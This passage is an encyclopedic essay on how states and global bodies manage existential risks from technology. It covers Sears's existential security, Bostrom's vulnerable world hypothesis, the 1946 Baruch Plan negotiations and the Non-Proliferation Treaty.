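# National and global approaches to managing existential risk from technology

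## National and global framings of existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition includes outcomes that some people survive, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers. The idea entered academic writing in the early 2000s, largely through the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some existential risks, such as asteroid impacts, are natural, but most of the political argument concerns human-made dangers: nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and, more recently, advanced AI.

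States, rather than any global authority, decide how to manage technologies that pose existential risks. Their governments answer to their own citizens, or to whichever smaller group keeps them in office, and watch their rivals. A national framing concerns a policy's effects on one state's citizens, security and power, while a global framing concerns its effects on all of humanity, whoever gains or loses power. The two framings often support the same policy, since a catastrophe that kills everyone kills the citizens of every state, but decisions are harder when they conflict.

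### Why the framings diverge

Suppose that ten equal states each run a programme that slightly raises the chance of a worldwide catastrophe. Ending one programme costs its state $3 billion and cuts the expected damage by $10 billion, or $1 billion for each state. In the global framing, every state should end its programme, because the world spends $3 billion to avoid $10 billion in expected damage. In the national framing, no state should, because it would spend $3 billion to spare its own citizens $1 billion. Yet if all ten stopped, each would spend $3 billion and avoid $10 billion in expected damage. A state that continued while the other nine stopped would do better still, avoiding $9 billion in expected damage and spending nothing. This is free riding, which means benefiting from protection that others pay for, and it can prevent an agreement that would leave every party better off.

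If each shutdown cut the damage by 40 billion, every government would find it worth doing alone, and the national and global framings would support the same decision. American officials reached roughly this conclusion about protecting the ozone layer when they estimated the costs and benefits in the 1980s. In existential cases, however, a national account leaves out most of the loss, because it omits foreigners and in practice gives little weight to people who might live centuries from now.

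Rivalry can also lead a country to take a risk that its own leaders would prefer everyone avoided. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Calculations ruled this out before the first test in 1945. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, supposes instead that the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of ending life on Earth, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. With about 2.3 billion people alive, about 140 million of them American, the expected deaths would have been 23 million in the global framing and 1.4 million in the national one. The leaders of the bomb project would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead.

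The example is not clear-cut, because a Nazi nuclear monopoly would have been terrible for most of humanity too, so a person who counted everyone equally might also have taken the gamble. Rivalry removes the better option, in which both sides wait. In a starker example, the 2023 survey *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* holds that people who see a war as a struggle for existence may rationally accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction over a 99 per cent chance of defeat. Even if the gamble removed all risk of defeat, that trade would make sense only to someone who thinks extinction is less than about ten times as bad as losing. Someone who looks only at the fate of one state might think so, but few people who give any weight to the rest of humanity would.

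### Obstacles to restraint between rivals

Waiting is hard partly because of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others feel less safe, so they all arm. This can happen even if no state wants a war. The American and Soviet arsenals together reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986.

The danger of the dilemma depends partly on the weapons involved. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after any attack, chiefly with submarines that no enemy could reliably find. Nuclear strategists widely credit this with steadying the rivalry, since neither side could gain much by firing first. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would then have come through relatively unharmed, or believed it would, and fear alone could have started a war. The danger also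 depends on how the states regard each other. Bostrom remarks that the same situation would be far less alarming between countries with a relationship like Finland and Sweden's.

Many dangerous technologies are dual use, meaning their civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. Bostrom would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers because a process that needs less energy or a smaller building would make a secret bomb programme easier, which he thinks outweighs the benefit of slightly cheaper electricity. A treaty that bans only the military use requires inspections of civilian plants, while banning the whole technology gives up its civilian benefits.

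Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply, using methods such as satellite photographs, accounts of nuclear material and visits by inspectors. But an inspector who can see enough to rule out cheating may also see things that a state has good reason to hide. Efforts to share nuclear safety technology have faced a related problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarizes work by Ding on American cooperation with Russia and China, in which sharing the more complex technologies required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

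Even good verification fails if it comes too late to prevent breakout, in which a state leaves or breaks an agreement and gains an advantage before others can detect the move and respond. If detection takes three months and an effective response another three, a violation that needs a year to produce an advantage is hardly worth trying, but one that needs four months is tempting. A state that expects its rival to break out has a reason to prepare its own breakout, which recreates the security dilemma among the treaty's members.

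### Sears on national, human and existential security

Governments can readily describe urgent dangers in the language of national security. In *Existential Security* (2020), the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears argued that this language does not suit dangers to humanity as a whole. He compared national security, which protects the state, and human security, which protects individual people, with his own framework of existential security, in which security policy protects humankind as distinct from any one state. *Human Security*, by Harries and Rodríguez, traces the human security framework to the United Nations Development Programme's 1994 report.

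Sears thought that both older frameworks had serious limitations in dealing with existential threats, and that applying the national one could make those threats worse. A state that relies on nuclear deterrence, for example, seeks safety by threatening a war that its own people might not survive. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, observes that survival now rests on the threat of total annihilation. In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, Sears described a more general mismatch between the destructive power people now hold and the old methods of protection, such as military force and the balance of power. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, reports a war game in which researchers in Washington and at MIT played out an American-Chinese conflict over Taiwan fifteen times.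 Three of the games ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. Because the players were not real leaders, the result does not predict how often a real conflict would end this way, but it does show that ordinary military reasoning can lead to nuclear war.

In his doctoral dissertation, defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023), Sears asked why governments keep treating a danger common to all humanity as a national matter. He built on securitization theory, developed by a group of scholars known as the Copenhagen School. They argue that an issue becomes a security matter when someone with standing presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued, demands exceptional measures, and persuades an audience to accept them. Macrosecuritization is the same process at the largest scale, in which states are persuaded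 to treat a danger to all humanity as a security emergency that calls for exceptional measures.

Sears's thesis is that macrosecuritization succeeds or fails with the great powers, because no world body can speak and act for humanity. Two stories compete for their leaders' attention. In one, the danger threatens humankind and the great powers must contain it together. In the other, the danger is what a rival might do with the technology, and safety lies in getting ahead. Sears named three conditions that decide between them:

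- how stable the distribution of power among states is;
- how much influence, and what interests, the domestic groups pressing each story have;
- what political leaders themselves believe about the threat.

When these favour the national story, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the technology, and exceptional measures go into the race.

Sears supported this with histories of the attempt at international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and artificial intelligence from 2014 onward. The atomic case fits his argument easily. The Soviet government rejected the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, as an inequitable attempt to preserve American dominance, according to work by Boudreaux and colleagues reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Haydn Belfield, an existential risk researcher at Cambridge,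 recounts in *Nathan Sears* (2023) that the dissertation asked why the great powers had agreed on extraordinary action against nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter, but not on climate change, the prohibition of nuclear weapons or AI. Belfield admired the work but doubted how it coded some cases. He questioned whether the ban on biological weapons should count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated on it with the largest such programme in history, and he considered the limits on anti-ballistic missiles an excellent example of great-power cooperation.

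The theory is nearly circular if the evidence that a national story "prevailed" is that leaders talked about rivals and refused to agree. Leaders who reject a treaty because they cannot verify it will also talk about national security. To count as a cause, the story has to be identifiable before the outcome and separately from practical obstacles such as verification. Three cases offer little help in separating the story from those obstacles. Research on other material is consistent with the theory, however. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) examines nuclear weapons and climate change and concludes that policy makers in a system of states tend to "eternalize" such threats, which suggests that leaders learn to live with them as permanent conditions.

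Realists, who see international relations as basically a competition for power, would say that Sears described the problem correctly but that persuasion will not solve it. Mearsheimer (2025), in *War and International Politics*, describes politics as fundamentally conflictual, with violence always possible, and argues that security competition among China, Russia and the United States has fully returned. Lewis-Jones offers a partial answer. He concedes that existential security will fail unless states come to see it as a national interest, but argues that they have reason to, since a nuclear catastrophe would destroy the state along with everything else. He therefore wants governments to move from security "against" an adversary to security "with" one. This is the most usable version of Sears's idea, because it does not ask governments to stop caring about their own survival. But it applies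 only when a danger would harm the state that creates it and that state's leaders believe this.

A different objection is that existential security might work too well. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who gets to define "humanity" and the measures that protect it. Powerful states have justified a good deal of violence in the name of humanity and civilization, and Hobson and Corry fear that a global security elite would present its own interests as everyone's. They also distinguish threats, which are direct and looming, from risks, which are conditions that might produce harm someday. An emergency over a threat can end, but emergency powers against risks have no natural stopping point. Sears had seen part of this himself. In a September 2020 conversation that Belfield recalls, he called his own work "guilty of papering-over difference" in the aim of creating a single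 humanity. The objection concerns who holds power and for how long, and gives no reason to doubt that a nuclear winter would harm people everywhere.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Sears explained why cooperation fails, and Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes what that failure could eventually lead to. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

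That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing highly illegal things. States also have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake. Human motives vary widely, so many actors follow their own interest and a few would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. This threshold is below extinction, so his hypothesis is easier to satisfy than a claim about existential risk.

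He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could have this effect.

| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A tiny minority wants to cause mass destruction, and now can | Policing that stops nearly every attempt, in every country |
| "Safe first strike": the side that attacks first survives | A few powerful states have strong incentives to attack | An authority that can bind states |
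| "Worse global warming": the climate is several times more sensitive to emissions | Vast numbers of people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons | Rules that every state must enforce |
| "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment destroys the planet | Everyone involved acts responsibly and miscalculates | More caution by those who go first, if others do not rush in after them |

The last row is more realistic than it sounds. Before the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, physicists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb released 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not add to the yield.

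The middle two rows matter most for the choice between national and global policy. In "safe first strike", governments themselves may cause a global catastrophe even if each has perfect control of its own territory. Bostrom says the solution is trivial under effective global governance. The global authority would order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors, as intrusive as necessary, to make sure that nobody rebuilt them. It might keep an arsenal of its own as a buffer against breakout. The difficulty is in creating such an authority, and Bostrom says little about how states would do that.

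Bostrom does argue against waiting until a black ball is in sight. Governments need time to explain a danger, answer objections, negotiate, and win over holdouts. That can take decades, while the interval between seeing the danger and needing the remedy may be short. He cites the Cold War, when decades of effort brought only limited disarmament even though every side accepted that nuclear war was a real possibility. He thinks it would be unsafe to count on a worse danger to concentrate minds, since a worse technology may also give states stronger reasons to cheat. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question and thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. This modest claim supports only modest conclusions, because thought experiments show that black balls are conceivable but give little evidence of how many there are.

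### The danger of a world authority

A world government created to prevent catastrophe could itself cause one. Competing states offer some protection, because if one falls to a tyrant, people elsewhere can resist, offer refuge, or show that another way of living works. Bostrom grants that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a pernicious ideology or special interest captured it, political progress might end for good, because the rulers could forbid every experiment that might reveal a better way. Surveillance increases this danger. He describes a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts human monitors to suspicious acts. He estimates that this would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

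By the definition at the start of this section, a permanent tyranny might count as an existential catastrophe, since it could destroy humanity's prospects without killing anyone. So even someone who cares only about existential risk has no automatic reason to favour a world authority. They have to compare the risk of disaster without a world authority to the risk that it becomes a permanent tyranny. Bostrom estimates neither risk and explicitly gives no overall verdict, though he thinks his argument should move people somewhat towards stronger governance.

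Defenders can narrow the proposal, since Bostrom's argument supports only the capacity to resolve disputes in which failure would devastate civilization. An institution with that capacity need not run schools, taxes or trade, but it would still have broad power if it could inspect any laboratory and overrule any army. Bostrom also allows that, under his hypothesis, the capacity could come from one superpower dominant enough to impose its will on everyone else in an emergency. Hobson and Corry's suspicion seems justified here, because a scheme that counts as global governance under the hypothesis could in practice be one nation's rule over the others, which would have good reason to arm against it beforehand.

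Treaties between states that remain independent are the less drastic option. They concentrate less power, and they leave free riding and breakout in play.

### May a government put its own citizens first?

Much of the disagreement between the national and global framings depends on whether a government may properly favor its own citizens, a moral question that is often missing from strategic arguments. If it may, the national framing is not simply short-sighted.

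One defence of partiality is that governments are accountable to their own citizens. Citizens pay for their government, obey its laws and can sometimes remove it, so a government that gave up some of their security to protect strangers, without their consent, would betray their trust. Bostrom similarly notes that a global institution would be more distant from individuals and from culturally cohesive "peoples" than most governments are, and that some would find it less legitimate. The philosopher David Miller went further in his 1995 book *On Nationality*, arguing that nations are communities whose members owe one another more than they owe outsiders, although outsiders keep basic rights.

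The opposing view is that where a person lives has no bearing on how much her life matters. Peter Singer's 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* argued that distance does not weaken the duty to prevent suffering when one can do so at modest sacrifice. Applied to existential risk, this view implies that it is morally arbitrary to count only the damage to one's own nation. It also raises the question of people not yet born, who cannot vote in any country. Lewis-Jones, drawing on the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, sees a conflict between present and future generations underlying the conflict between national and existential security. How much weight future generations receive depends on the ethical theory one adopts.

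Robert Goodin's 1988 article *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* suggests a position between the national and global framings. Goodin treated special duties to compatriots as a way of sharing out duties that people owe to everyone, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a particular doctor. This arrangement is justified while each state looks after its own people, but not when states endanger one another's citizens. Goodin also pointed out that governments may do some things to their citizens, such as conscript them, that they may not do to foreigners, so favouring compatriots does not mean treating foreigners worse in every respect.

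That distinction matters for existential risk. A government that spends more on hospitals at home than abroad withholds a benefit from foreigners, but one that runs a programme with some chance of killing everyone endangers billions of people who never agreed to it. A moderate believer in national partiality can object to that as strongly as Singer would. Self-defence remains the hard case, because a government may believe that if it holds back, an enemy will run the same risk anyway and win. Partiality then matters less than whether the enemy really would go ahead, and whether the two sides could stop together and each check that the other had stopped.

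## The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, 1944 to 1949

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal, presented at the United Nations in June 1946, to put the dangerous parts of nuclear technology under an international authority and eventually abolish the atomic bomb. The United States was then the only country with the bomb, so it was offering to give up a monopoly. The Soviet government refused, and tested its own bomb in August 1949. People still disagree about whether a better offer could have prevented the arms race.

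### From Bohr's warning to American policy

Scientists proposed international control before anyone had tested a bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both men to tell the Soviet Union about the American bomb project and open negotiations. Bohr warned of an arms race and wanted a complete exchange of scientific information and some "guarantee of common security". Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history written for its lessons about newer technologies such as AI, note that he did not specify how inspection would work, what order the steps would follow or how weapons would be disposed of. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr believed he had made an impact on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mostly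 came to suspect that he was a security risk.

American officials first approached international control by asking how long their monopoly on the bomb would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior administrators of wartime science, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American programme that built the bomb), usually said twenty. The length of the lead largely determined how much the United States would give up by accepting international control in exchange for protection against other countries' bombs, and a twenty-year lead was a good reason to keep the monopoly instead.

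Groves was so confident partly because he believed the United States and its allies could corner the world's uranium. Their effort to do so was a state secret, so few people could examine his reasoning, and secrecy rules stifled Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard when they disagreed. Many in government accepted his estimate, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

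After August 1945 the scientists could argue in public. They told journalists, radio audiences and congressmen that there was no "atomic secret" to protect, because the basic physics was already public and the rest was a matter of industry and money. About thirty of them lobbied in Washington from October to December. They had great prestige, but the diplomat George Kennan reported that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". They also put much of their energy into a domestic fight over whether soldiers or civilians would run atomic energy in the United States. The historian Barton Bernstein thought that this left the plans for international control short of critical attention. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought that the United States could not keep it for long.

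By then the US government had committed itself to seeking international control. In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that the bomb was a means of destruction "hitherto unknown", that there could be no adequate military defence against it, and that no nation could keep a monopoly. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had expected the bomb to strengthen his bargaining position with the Soviets. When it did not, he adopted a cooperative plan that Bush had drafted. Stalin agreed in December to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly authorized it in January 1946.

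### What the Atomic Development Authority would have owned

On 7 January 1946, before the General Assembly had approved the Commission, Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American position. He did so partly to keep atomic diplomacy in the State Department and away from Congress. Acheson's committee gave the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development agency; J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory; and three company executives. In seven weeks they produced what is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

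In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the scheme that most people had in mind, in which states would renounce the bomb and inspectors would check that they kept their word. Much of the work that leads to a power station also leads to a bomb, so an inspector who finds a uranium mine still has to find out what its owner intends. The consultants cited an estimate that one diffusion plant, which separates the explosive isotope of uranium, would need 300 inspectors. These inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, and the consultants doubted that able people would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the science, and could not look intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Each state's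 suspicion of the others would give it a motive to start a secret programme, an instance of the security dilemma.

Their solution was to change what counted as a violation. If an international agency had the sole legal right to mine uranium, anyone else who opened a mine would be committing a violation, whatever their purpose. Inspectors could look for forbidden activities without having to judge motives.

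The proposed Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium by owning or leasing the deposits, and would run the mines and refineries. Uranium mattered most because no other natural material can sustain a chain reaction. The Authority would also own the plants that separated uranium, the reactors that made plutonium and the stocks of both materials, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and run research reactors, and later power reactors, on fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants expected the Authority's own plants to produce about half of all atomic power if the industry grew large. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is a much weaker body that inspects plants owned by others.

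Leasing fuel to national reactors seemed safe because the Authority would first denature it, mixing in another isotope that made the fuel unusable in bombs unless it went through a difficult separation. Critics attacked this idea as soon as the report was published. Within two weeks of publication, according to the State Department's press release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), Groves had convened leading Manhattan Project scientists to assess how much protection denaturing gave. The consultants had admitted that the method was not foolproof but relied on it heavily, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that later experience has not supported their confidence in denaturing.

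### How much warning the world would have

The consultants wanted any plan to warn other nations early enough for them to act, alone or together. The warning would depend on how a state cheated. A secret programme that began with an illegal mine would have to go through every stage from ore to bomb, and the consultants thought such a large effort would be impossible to hide. A state that diverted the fuel from one licensed power reactor would have to shut the reactor down, clean and separate the material, and build weapons plants. They estimated that it might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

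That estimate did not cover a state that seized the Authority's own plants on its territory. This was the more dangerous case because those plants could make weapons material. The seizure itself would be the warning, and the time left after it would depend on how much usable material was on the site. The consultants therefore wanted small stockpiles, denatured or dilute where feasible, and plants designed to pose as little danger as possible. They did not expect United Nations guards to hold a plant against the country around it. Their main protection was to spread the Authority's plants and stocks among nations, so that if one country seized those on its soil, others could take over those on theirs.

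Breakout would remain possible but would gain the violator little. But if the agreement collapsed, several countries would be left with the most dangerous factories in the world, including some countries that might never have built their own. The arrangement also required the United States, which had all the large plants, to give up its lead so that others could feel safe.

The plan had global aims, but the consultants defended it on national grounds too. One of their criteria was that if the plan failed, "any nation such as the United States" should still be relatively secure. They also argued that once several countries could launch a surprise atomic attack, Americans would be at a disadvantage because they were reluctant to start wars. Anyone who accepted that argument and expected the American monopoly to be short could support international control even if they cared little about people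 in other countries.

### What Baruch changed

In March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. On 14 June he told the new Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as the Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) recounts. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with his own plan.

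| | Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | An authority owns all dangerous activities | An authority owns or manages the activities that threaten world security, and licenses or inspects the rest | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| Penalties | None stated | Swift and certain punishment, possibly by atomic attack | Whatever each state's own laws provide |
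| Security Council veto | Not discussed | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |
| American bombs | Given up at a stage left open | Given up once the authority could stop anyone else building one | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

OSTI's *International Control*, part of a history published by the US Department of Energy, credits Baruch with one major change, the addition of enforcement. The consultants had deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on specific penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could block with its veto. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he wanted a simple majority to decide. Zaidi and Dafoe list two further changes. Baruch left uranium mining and refining to private industry, and he made a survey of Soviet resources an early step.

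The veto dominated the public argument, though it probably deserved less attention. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, all saw that it would hardly matter in a crisis. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could take whatever action they chose, including war, regardless of a United Nations vote. Baruch could therefore have conceded the point without losing much, but he had told the American public that it was essential, which left him little room to give it up. The Soviet government had its own reason to care. The United States and its friends had most of the votes, so without a veto they could lawfully authorize an attack on the Soviet Union.

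### How the order of steps looked from Moscow

The order of steps was a harder problem, and it predated Baruch. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the Authority would take over raw materials first, then production plants, and explosives last. The United States could keep making bombs in the meantime, and Acheson's committee left the stopping date to a future American decision. The committee was also careful about what the United States would disclose early. It estimated that the information needed for the first round of talks might save a capable country up to one of the five years it would need to build a bomb.

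The Soviet Union would have had to give up the most in the early steps, showing foreigners its uranium deposits and atomic facilities while the Americans kept their bombs and went on building more. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the plan allowed this. Wallace made the same complaint to Truman. He wrote that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before it decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since Washington could learn what it wanted and then walk away.

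The survey would also have produced a list of targets. This was a realistic worry, because well-known Americans were calling for an attack. Generals including Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay argued for using force before the Soviet Union had the bomb. According to a member of one audience, the philosopher Bertrand Russell did too, because he thought the alternative was a far more destructive war later. Russell believed an American attack would be best for humanity, which shows that a global perspective does not guarantee a peaceful policy. Such an argument gives the government facing attack no reason to feel reassured.

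Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, because it required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months, before anyone had a working system for finding Soviet ones. Historians doubt that Moscow expected Washington to accept. Each government had proposed that the other give up its advantage first, and Zaidi and Dafoe think it would have been very hard to design any sequence that left both feeling safe. Drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, they trace much of the difficulty to a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack and, in Stalin's eyes, perhaps to unrest at home. The Americans also had something to hide, since they had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946, while one of their war plans that year assumed a need for 196.

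### Supporters who expected a refusal

Some of the people who made international control official policy did not believe in it. Zaidi and Dafoe call them cautious or cynical cooperators. Most were realists, who put national power first and doubted that the bomb had changed international politics. They were a minority of the plan's supporters but held powerful positions. They backed the plan because negotiating was popular at home, the Soviet Union would take the blame if the talks failed, and the offer was safe, since the United States would give up nothing until late in the process. Historians now think Baruch himself was weakly committed at best. He and his associates preferred no deal to a softer one, because they expected the United States to dominate in atomic weapons for decades.

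Truman's views are harder to determine. He liked the idea of international control enough to let a proposal go forward, but by the middle of 1946 he thought concessions would not work against an aggressive Soviet foreign policy. The discovery of Soviet atomic spies in February had already turned much of the public against sharing anything. Before the end of the year, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

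This complicates Sears's account, in which a global story and a national one compete for leaders' support. In 1946 the American government adopted a global proposal for largely national reasons and dropped it when those reasons weakened. The coalition behind it may not have been possible otherwise. Byrnes had failed in late 1945 partly because he shut out sceptical senators, and Truman chose Baruch to win over people like them. But the terms that reassured them made the plan worse for Moscow. The episode does help Sears answer the charge of circularity, because some evidence of the national story predates the talks. In January 1946 Groves told Congress that without an enforceable world ban, America and its allies must have "exclusive supremacy". Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945.

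### The votes and the Soviet bomb

In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway discusses Soviet documents from the autumn of 1946 that show how Stalin handled the negotiations. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject all verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the Baruch Plan at the General Assembly as a device for keeping the American monopoly. In November Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

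At the end of December the Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then had to go through the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. In March 1947 the Council asked for a second report, but by the middle of that year even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks. In November 1948 draft instructions to the Soviet delegation described a narrower idea, a quota on atomic production, as useless unless it came with a ban on the weapons.

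The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. The United States had more than 100 atomic bombs by then. In November 1952 it tested a hydrogen bomb, which was far more powerful, and by 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

### Could control have succeeded?

Many accounts treat 1946 as a missed chance. For example, the Nuclear Museum's introduction to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes the report as an opportunity to avoid the arms race. Baruch then amended the proposal, and the Soviet Union rejected it. On this view, a more generous American offer might have worked.

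Zaidi and Dafoe disagree, judging that there were more than enough causes for the failure. Both governments lacked real commitment, and they were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. No order of steps suited both, and effective monitoring was intrusive. Better-informed policymaking would probably not have changed the result. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as roughly equal military power on the two sides, leaders far more worried about an arms race, or Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945. The historian Vladislav Zubok has suggested that Stalin's death then might have brought more accommodating successors.

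Calling the plan's failure "overdetermined" may be too strong, because the obstacles were connected, as Zaidi and Dafoe say. The problem of sequence helped weaken support on both sides, and an American promise to stop making bombs early might have eased more than one difficulty. Zaidi and Dafoe also rely mostly on American history, because historians have written much less about Soviet decisions.

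The Soviet evidence nonetheless supports their conclusion about 1946. Holloway reads the cables as an effort to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly by offering a reasonable-sounding alternative, and he finds no sign in them that Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. A Soviet crash programme to build a bomb was already under way. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. That is a late recollection, and part of Gromyko's explanation was that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. The cables also date from a time when Washington had stopped seeking an agreement, so they cannot show how Stalin would have answered a serious offer a year earlier. But Stalin did not seem to fear an arms race and he opposed foreign inspectors on his territory, so he was unlikely to accept even the original Acheson-Lilienthal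 terms, which included international mines and the right to survey his country for ore.

If there was a real chance of international control, it came before Hiroshima, when Bohr made his proposal. Neither side had a bomb, and Stalin had not yet begun his crash programme. Telling him about the project would have given away less than Churchill supposed, because Soviet spies were already inside it. But Bohr had no plan for making control work, and the two leaders who could have tried it were not interested.

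## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments eventually settled for leaving existing bombs in national hands and trying to stop other countries from building their own. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise not to build them.

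### The bargain of 1968

The preamble to the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), begins with a threat to everyone, "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war". The articles that follow divide countries into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states.

| Article | What the parties agreed |
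|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states will not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states build them |
| II | All other parties will neither build nor acquire them |
| III | Parties without nuclear weapons will accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material |
| IV | Every party may use nuclear energy peacefully, and those that can will share the technology |
| V | All parties will share any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, an idea since abandoned |
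| VI | All parties will negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and to disarm |
| VII | Groups of states may ban nuclear weapons from their own regions |
| VIII | The parties may amend the treaty, and may meet every five years to review it |
| IX | A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 |
| X | A party may leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests |

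Under the cutoff date in Article IX, the nuclear-weapon states are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament, so the parties without weapons made a definite commitment not to acquire them in return for a promise to negotiate. Argentine critics called this "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

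Those parties also gained reassurance about their neighbours, which mattered more to many of them than reactors did. When two neighbours both renounce the bomb and let inspectors in, each has less reason to arm. This eases the security dilemma between non-nuclear states, but not between the nuclear powers.

### Why the treaty suited the superpowers

The American and Soviet delegations presented identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967. Their governments agreed on little else during the Vietnam War, but both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. Soviet leaders particularly feared a West German bomb. The United States made it easier for Moscow to sign by dropping the idea of a NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germans would have served. American officials worried that an ally with its own bomb could start a war that the United States would have to fight. Under their reading of Article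 I, the United States could still station bombs in allied countries if it kept control of them.

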